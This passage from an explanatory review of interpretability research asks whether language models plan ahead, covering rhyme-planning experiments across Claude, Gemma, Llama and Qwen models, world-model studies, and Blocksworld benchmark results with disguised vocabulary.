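| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
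| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relies on the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced one layer at a time in this model, the last word had a strong effect in the early layers, but at around layer 30 the effect shifted to the line break, where it peaked at 63% in layer 33. The sample was small, with only five pairs of prompts, and their rates at that layer ranged from 40% to 90%. But steering with averages over 100 lines per rhyme showed the same shift, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break in layers 30 to 40.

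In the other models, the line-break token contains information about the rhyme, perhaps only because it attends to the last word of the line, but the models don't use that information there.

Size can't fully explain the difference, because Llama-3 70B is much larger than Gemma-3 27B and has no planning site at the line break. Tokenization can't fully explain it either. Qwen and Llama treat the comma and the line break as one token, while the Gemma-3 models have a token for each, but replacing the line break in the smaller Gemma-3 models had no effect. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes the 27B model.

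### Why the studies disagree

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. Both find that the last word matters in nearly every model and that the line break matters in Gemma-3 27B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B, the other model in which *What's the plan?* found a strong effect at the line break. The two studies differ on whether an effect at the last word is evidence of a plan.

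Replacing every activation at "fright" with those from "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. That would change the rhyme whether the model planned it or improvised it, since both processes depend on the word to be rhymed. Steering the last word in the lower layers, where it usually worked in the 23 models, can't distinguish the two either. Intervening at the line break leaves the original word in place, so the model can still attend to it. If the rhyme changes anyway, the model must have been relying on something it had computed from that word and stored at a different token.

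A change of rhyme at the last word therefore can't establish planning on its own, so the evidence for planning in most of these models depends on the middle words. *What's the plan?* and Hanna and Ameisen get different results on the middle words for models from the same Qwen3 family, probably because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it supplied the last word, which could hide a small contribution from the middle words. *What's the plan?* removed the first line, so that any preference for the rhyme had to come from the middle words, and then looked for any preference above chance. That test can detect much weaker preparation, but a positive result can also come from a shared subject. Both papers' results would follow if the middle words make the rhyme only slightly more likely.

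The studies also edit different things. A feature for "rabbit" represents one word and its meaning, while an average over lines ending in "-ight" represents a sound shared by many words. The average is easier to find, and it suits a model that has settled on a sound without choosing a word. But it provides little evidence about whether a model chooses a particular ending and builds a sentence around it, which is what Lindsey and colleagues reported.

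### Smaller models under closer inspection

In two sets of experiments, researchers looked for Claude's mechanism in small models and didn't find it. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights and was trained further to follow requests. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." At each step up to the last word, they looked for a feature that represented "habit" and also affected the words before it, and found none. One group of features responded to the sounds of words and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the end, as they would if the model had improvised.

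The same model does appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. In Python, this requires an extra instruction that ends in `x[1]`, because Python numbers elements from 0. A feature promoting "1" was already active when the model reached the comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second element.

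Another task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. When the model wrote the first bracket of this formula, a feature for the later "2" was already active. Without the feature, the model wrote a program that called itself repeatedly and gave wrong answers.

Nainani and colleagues found planning in 13 of the 24 programming tasks they could classify and improvisation in the other 11. They found no clear rule for when the model did which, and it sometimes switched within a task. These tasks are closer to everyday uses of language models than couplets are, but a familiar idiom could explain some of the results. Programmers often follow the name of a list with a comma and a sorting instruction, so a feature for "1" might support a stock pattern without the model having chosen a goal.

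The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for two incompatible continuations, the "2" of the correct formula and a minus sign. It continued toward the minus sign and wrote 1 + 2(n − 1), which gives 5 instead of 10 for a three-layer pyramid. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. So the base model already forms plans, and instruction tuning seems to help it choose among them. But the comparison covers few tasks, and the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

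The other experiments come from Éric Jacopin, who works with open models on a single consumer graphics card. Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) first reported that Claude's planning site also existed in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The test poems had four lines and stopped just before the last word. In one poem, Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. The probability that Gemma's next word would be "around" was 46% when the change was made at the final token of the prompt, and stayed near 5 in 100 million at every other position.

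The replication produced a sharp peak like the one in Claude, but in a different place. The peak is at the final token, immediately before the rhyme, where a model that improvises should also be sensitive. Jacopin acknowledged this in a corrected version in July 2026 and added that edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

In September, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) extended the intervention to four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Jacopin analysed 444 combinations of poem and alternative rhyme. The edit had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and in all 247 it was most effective at the final token. Random features had a much weaker effect, but it was also usually greatest at that token, because an edit made just before the output has the most direct route to it.

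These poems left the model only one word to write, so it had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut them off at the last line break, had the models write the whole final line, and made the edit at the break. In Gemma 2 2B, the edit put the added word at the start of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the line often kept the original rhyme, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." The number of lines with the new rhyme rose only from 21 to 38, and the increase was no longer statistically significant once Jacopin excluded lines that ended in the added word.

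The choice of features could explain the difference. Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing backwards from a finished line, whereas Jacopin chose features by the words they promote in the output. Features chosen that way may be better at making a model write "around" immediately than at representing it as a later goal. Jacopin's last experiment avoids this problem by using no features. It takes two poems that are identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaces all the activations at the line break in one with those from the other. In Gemma 2 2B, only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The test could detect an effect on 1.4% of lines, far below the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues reported for their edits. The other models either rhymed too rarely on these poems or weren't tested.

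This is strong evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't use the line break to carry its rhyme, and it fits what Ma and Rui found in other small models. It doesn't rule out all preparation, because replacing the activations at the line break leaves the last word of the third line untouched, and the model can still get the rhyme from that word. The position of the intervention also helps explain why six other techniques, including steering with averages much like those in *What's the plan?*, had failed completely when Jacopin tried them on the same model. Jacopin applied the averages just before the rhyme, whereas *What's the plan?* applied them at the end of the previous line.

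### A later Claude model

Anthropic's researchers returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The closer the reconstruction is to the original, the more information the description must have preserved.

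At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Such descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers tested this one. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break only. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

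The effect at the line break is therefore not specific to Claude 3.5 Haiku or its transcoder. Otherwise, this evidence is weaker than the earlier study's. It concerns one couplet, and the steering succeeded only about half the time. Some of the output was odd, such as a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edit also introduced cheese, which could lead the model to mention mice without any plan. The example just quoted keeps the comparison from the original line and changes only its last two words, so it shows that the line break influences the ending but gives little evidence that the model rebuilt the line around the new ending.

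### How a plan reaches the later words

In the open models where researchers have traced this in detail, attention carries information about the rhyme to where the model uses it. Ma and Rui identified five attention heads in Gemma-3 27B, in layers 28 and 30, that copy this information from the last word of the line to the line break. Giving these heads the values they would have had with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break in the most effective layer. In a simpler version of the test, changing only the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word did almost nothing. Changing random heads had no effect.

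*What's the plan?* traced the next stage in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. In four couplets, the researchers gave these two heads the values they had under steering and left the model otherwise unsteered. This reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between the original continuation and the new one. For example, after a line about "reddish brick", the model had originally written "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Changing the two heads was enough to make it prefer "sun and rain" to "every trick".

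So these models use the key–value cache to keep a result from an earlier token until it is useful. Nobody has found them revising the rhyme as the line develops, or comparing finished lines before choosing one. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, so it represents more than one possible ending. But the experiments don't show that it works out a line for each and picks the better one, as cgdl's definition of planning requires.

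The heads in Gemma2 9B attend to the rhyme throughout the line but affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end. Qwen3 also retrieves the rhyme late, so much of the preparation in both models takes place within the last phrase. Claude chooses a comparison earlier, at the fourth word of a seven-word line, which is the best evidence of a model shaping most of a sentence around its last word. In a small question-answering experiment, *What's the plan?* also found signs that Gemma3 27B chooses a verb to agree with an answer that comes several tokens later. None of these experiments tested planning for anything as long as Benzon's five-part stories.

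Planning in these models seems to rely on separate mechanisms for different tasks rather than a general faculty. The two attention heads involved in rhyming in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions, while a different head in layer 39 seems important for that task. Qwen3 also uses separate mechanisms to choose an article and to find a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn such abilities piecemeal, starting with those that reduce their training loss the most. Ordinary text often requires a choice between "a" and "an" but rarely contains couplets, so a model with limited capacity might learn to prepare for a noun but not for a rhyme.

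The same reasoning may explain why backward planning appears later than forward planning as models grow. A model can often represent a coming rhyme by remembering a sound from the previous line. To prepare for the rhyme, it also has to learn which words lead up to which endings, and these differ for every kind of sentence. Hanna and Ameisen propose that models learn this only after they have exhausted simpler ways of improving their predictions.

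## Does apparent planning survive on unfamiliar material?

If models learn to plan separately for different kinds of text, a mechanism learned for one kind may be useless for another. Researchers can test how far an ability extends by giving a model material unlike its training text. If planning relies on patterns stored from training, it should get worse as the material becomes less familiar, because fewer of those patterns apply. It should decline less if the model uses a general procedure that works on whatever the prompt contains.

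Neither outcome is conclusive. A general procedure can fail on new material for reasons unrelated to the procedure. If someone gave the route-finding program a map in an unfamiliar format, it might misread the travel times and print a bad route, but it would still be comparing routes.

A rule that never looks ahead can also succeed on any number of new cases. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle for planning programs, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one at a time. Putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up solves any such puzzle. A program that follows this recipe could handle hundreds of blocks in new arrangements, using the goal only to choose the next block.

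### How far shallow rules go

An n-gram rule predicts the next token from what followed the last few tokens in the training text. If a story has reached "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed exactly those words. Another drops "tired" and counts what followed "the dog", and a third accepts any word in place of "tired". *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) used 378 such rules, each based on up to seven tokens, to see how well they describe a transformer's predictions.

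Nguyen trained a model with 160 million weights on simple children's stories. For each of about 22,000 predictions in new stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's. The rule's top choice matched the model's 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

These percentages are high partly because the rule was chosen from 378 candidates after the model had made its prediction. A method fixed in advance, which used the longest recent sequence that also occurred in the training text, agreed with the model 56.7% of the time. Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation because it doesn't predict which rule will fit. A model can also plan and still agree with a rule. If it writes "an" because it represents the later word "elephant", it will match any rule that predicts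 "an". Still, the figures suggest that a model has little need to plan when predicting most words in simple prose.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for rules inside four language models that had to answer arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" immediately. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. For example, if one rule makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers from 140 to 160, and a third for answers ending in 8, only 158 fits all three.

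The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most influential neurons for each operation as heuristics, or rules of thumb, of this kind. Accuracy on the sums a heuristic applied to was about 95%, and fell by an average of 29 percentage points when all the neurons for that type of heuristic were switched off. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The models made mistakes when the relevant heuristics gave the right answer too little combined support.

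Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models had neither memorised the sums nor learned a general algorithm. A collection of narrow rules can therefore give correct answers to a wide range of sums without resembling the method taught in schools. Something similar could be true of planning, so a model that solves many new problems doesn't necessarily have one general way of solving them.

### Recovering the structure behind the data

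To plan in an unfamiliar situation, a model needs to work out what each action would lead to. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether transformers learn to do this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained models in the style of GPT-2 on routes through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The best model chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan. Its performance also fell sharply when they repeatedly forced it to take detours. They concluded that it had not recovered the street map.

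Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same model. They could read the taxi's current position from the activations, and the model used this information. When they edited the activations to place the taxi next to its destination, the model output the turn that would reach it from the new position. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. They also found a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination, which they call a goal compass. Steering the compass north or south made the taxi go that way. Removing it left the turns legal, but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations.

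The errors came from the model losing track of its position, though an observer who saw only the outputs would have attributed them to a faulty map. Training routes began 9 moves from the destination, whereas half of the test routes began at least 32 moves away. Training almost never included cases where the model was late in a long ride and still far from the destination. In those cases, the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. The model then made turns that would have been legal at a different intersection. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors.

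The model reached its destination on 81% of the longer routes, but this success could also mislead an observer. In a city laid out mostly as a grid, a taxi that tends to turn towards its destination will often arrive without having chosen any later street in advance. Beckmann and colleagues showed that the model represents where it is going, but they did not show that it works out how to get there.

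A second test by Vafa's group used planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force F between two masses a distance r apart:

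F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the model further to predict gravitational forces, using 1% of the true values for our solar system as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version of the test, they used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), that doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when they applied it to predictions from a simpler method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

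This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the deepest explanation of the data, but weaker evidence that the model had only shallow rules for orbits. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse, as Kepler described. A model could predict such orbits in any solar system from their geometry, without calculating forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) also shows that the failure isn't inherent in transformers, which did learn the Newtonian model when a few general assumptions were built in, such as that nearby positions should have similar representations and that recent observations matter most.

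Vafa and colleagues found that models of the board game Othello tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with some pieces wrong but the right set of legal moves. The taxi model likewise gives similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns. Vafa and colleagues consider this a shortcut that next-token training encourages. Beckmann and colleagues point out that a model that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal turn. But a planner needs to know more than which moves are legal now, because positions that allow the same moves can lead to different outcomes.

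### Blocksworld in disguise

Mystery Blocksworld tests planning more directly. It keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. For example, suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. The substitute words in the version below come from the original test.

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Start | C is on A | C craves A |
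| Goal | A is on B | A craves B |
| Step 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Step 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| Step 3 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| Step 4 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |

The prompt explains the rules in the same vocabulary. The rule that the hand can't pick up a block with another on top becomes a rule that nobody may attack an object that another object craves. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it never uses the meanings of the names.

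Apparent planning did not survive on unfamiliar material in early language models. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports that moderately sized models solved 60% to 70% of the plain puzzles, but ordinary chat models solved almost none of the disguised ones. In the paper's own tests on 300 four-block puzzles, the share solved fell from 40% to 2% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 92% to 18% for GPT-4.1 when the puzzles were disguised.

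Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher who helped create the benchmark, interpreted the gap as a sign of approximate retrieval. On this account, a language model reconstructs something that resembles what it has read, rather than looking up exact records as a database does. Texts about stacking blocks are common, so a model can produce a plausible plan for the plain version. The disguised version doesn't resemble those texts, so the apparent planning disappears. Kambhampati therefore recommended using language models to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

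A more gradual version of the test supports part of this account. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) took 40 Blocksworld problems and progressively replaced the names with meaningless ones. Qwen 2.5 72B, a 2024 model, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. Renaming didn't change the shortest solutions, so the vocabulary must have caused the decline. But the sample is small, and the model still solved 16 of the 40 problems when every name was meaningless. Retrieval based on familiar names can't explain those 16 solutions, though some could be lucky guesses because the problems were fairly short.

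The disguise can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to planning. A person who had to use "left" to mean "right" would make mistakes even with a good plan. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote 14 new disguises and tested QwQ-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, on these and the original. Its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the disguise. It did worst when the new names suggested a coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, and better when the names were unrelated to one another. Such a large effect from the choice of unfamiliar words is hard to explain if the only problem is a lack of familiar text to retrieve.

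The researchers also found that the model adapts to the new words as it reasons. At first, its activations for "attack" had little in common with those for the words that meant "pick up" in other disguises. Over about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the activations became more alike. When the researchers averaged these later activations across disguises and added the result early in the model's reasoning on new puzzles, accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points. Even random changes in the early layers helped a little, perhaps because they weakened the words' ordinary meanings. The model therefore forms a representation of what "attack" does in the puzzle, which helps it reach a solution. The original disguise might have appeared in its training text, but the researchers invented the other 14 for this study, so the model can't have learned their words' meanings in training.

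### Newer scores

The gap has since narrowed considerably. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and package delivery. The hardest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The disguised versions replaced every name with a random string. The models couldn't use tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

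| Solver | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved more of the plain problems than a planner that had won an international competition, and almost as many of the disguised ones, in which the names were meaningless. It wrote much more reasoning for the disguised problems.

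The model's reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised puzzle, so it might have retrieved a familiar method. It recognised the puzzle consistently in four domains and never in the other four. Its total fell by 7 in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others, so recognition can't explain why its scores stayed high.

Results for other recent models are less consistent. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested two models on Mystery Blocksworld without a planning program. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. But GPT-5.4 also solved only 21% of an undisguised warehouse domain, so its low score on Mystery Blocksworld may have little to do with the disguise. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades for the same answers varied by several percentage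 points between runs.

Approximate retrieval was a reasonable explanation for GPT-4.1, which solved none of the disguised problems in Corrêa and colleagues' test. It is a poor explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro if it means retrieving plans that resemble the answer. A defender could argue that newer models retrieve methods instead. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often put every block on the table first, a method it could have read in a textbook. But a method that works on objects, rules and goals that first appear in the prompt is not a stored plan, and the program that uses minimax also got its method from someone else.

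These scores come from models that write long reasoning before they answer. They are evidence about what many forward passes can do together, with the text as working memory, but provide little evidence about how much planning happens in one pass.

### Proofs that nobody had written

A model can't have stored a whole proof that didn't yet exist. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The mathematics site *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* described the result that month in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" A linear operator moves the points of a space around. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, moves most points but leaves its axis where it was. The question was whether every bounded operator on a certain kind of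 infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, must similarly keep some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal Anthropic model found a way to construct an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The model may have learned every technique in the proof from published mathematics, as human mathematicians do. But the question was still open, so no one had published a combination of techniques that answered it. The model therefore can't have been reproducing a stored proof, and approximate retrieval alone doesn't explain how it found the right combination.

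Like the Blocksworld scores, the proof is not evidence about planning within one forward pass. A system that can write out attempts and reject the failures could in principle reach the same proof whether it planned extensively within each pass or only chose a sensible next step.

### Many narrow mechanisms or one general one?

These results fit Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that models learn to plan piecemeal, which lies between the sceptics' position and the view that models have a general ability to plan. On this account, a model contains many narrow planning mechanisms, each learned where it reduced the training loss. One might choose "an" to suit a coming noun, another might carry a rhyme to the end of a line, and a third might favour turns towards a destination. Each could work on new combinations of words or places, so none would be a list of stored plans. But a model with all three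 might still be unable to prepare for other kinds of ending.

Studies of models' internals give this position some support. Gemma2 9B, for example, has separate mechanisms for rhyme and question answering. In the arithmetic study, about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important for that operation alone. Even the parts of a single skill can develop separately, since the taxi model learned to represent legal turns and the direction of its goal before it could locate itself precisely.

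Behaviour can be similarly uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 plain problems in a domain about collecting spanners but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers. The best conventional planner solved 30 and 31, so the two domains were about equally hard for a general search method. Gemini may have better methods for some domains than for others, but the length of the solutions or the amount of text in the prompt might also explain the difference.

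Testing a model on new vocabulary is a poor way to tell whether it plans with one general mechanism or many narrow ones. QwQ-32B can learn from context that "attack" means "pick up", and it could then use a narrow mechanism it already has for picking things up. A better test would use an unfamiliar kind of goal, such as ending every sentence with the name of something smaller than the first thing named in that sentence. Few texts follow such a rule, so training would hardly have rewarded a special mechanism for it. The result would favour a general mechanism if the model represented a suitable ending early in the sentence and chose the middle words to lead up to it, and narrow ones if it wrote an ordinary sentence and looked for a smaller object only at the end.

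Researchers could also train two models on the same text, but remove rhyming verse from one model's copy, and then teach both to write couplets from a few examples in the prompt. If models plan with a general mechanism, the one trained without rhyming verse should still prepare for its rhymes once it has learned the rule. If they plan with separate narrow mechanisms, that model should still choose "a" and "an" correctly but not choose each rhyming word until it reaches the end of the line.
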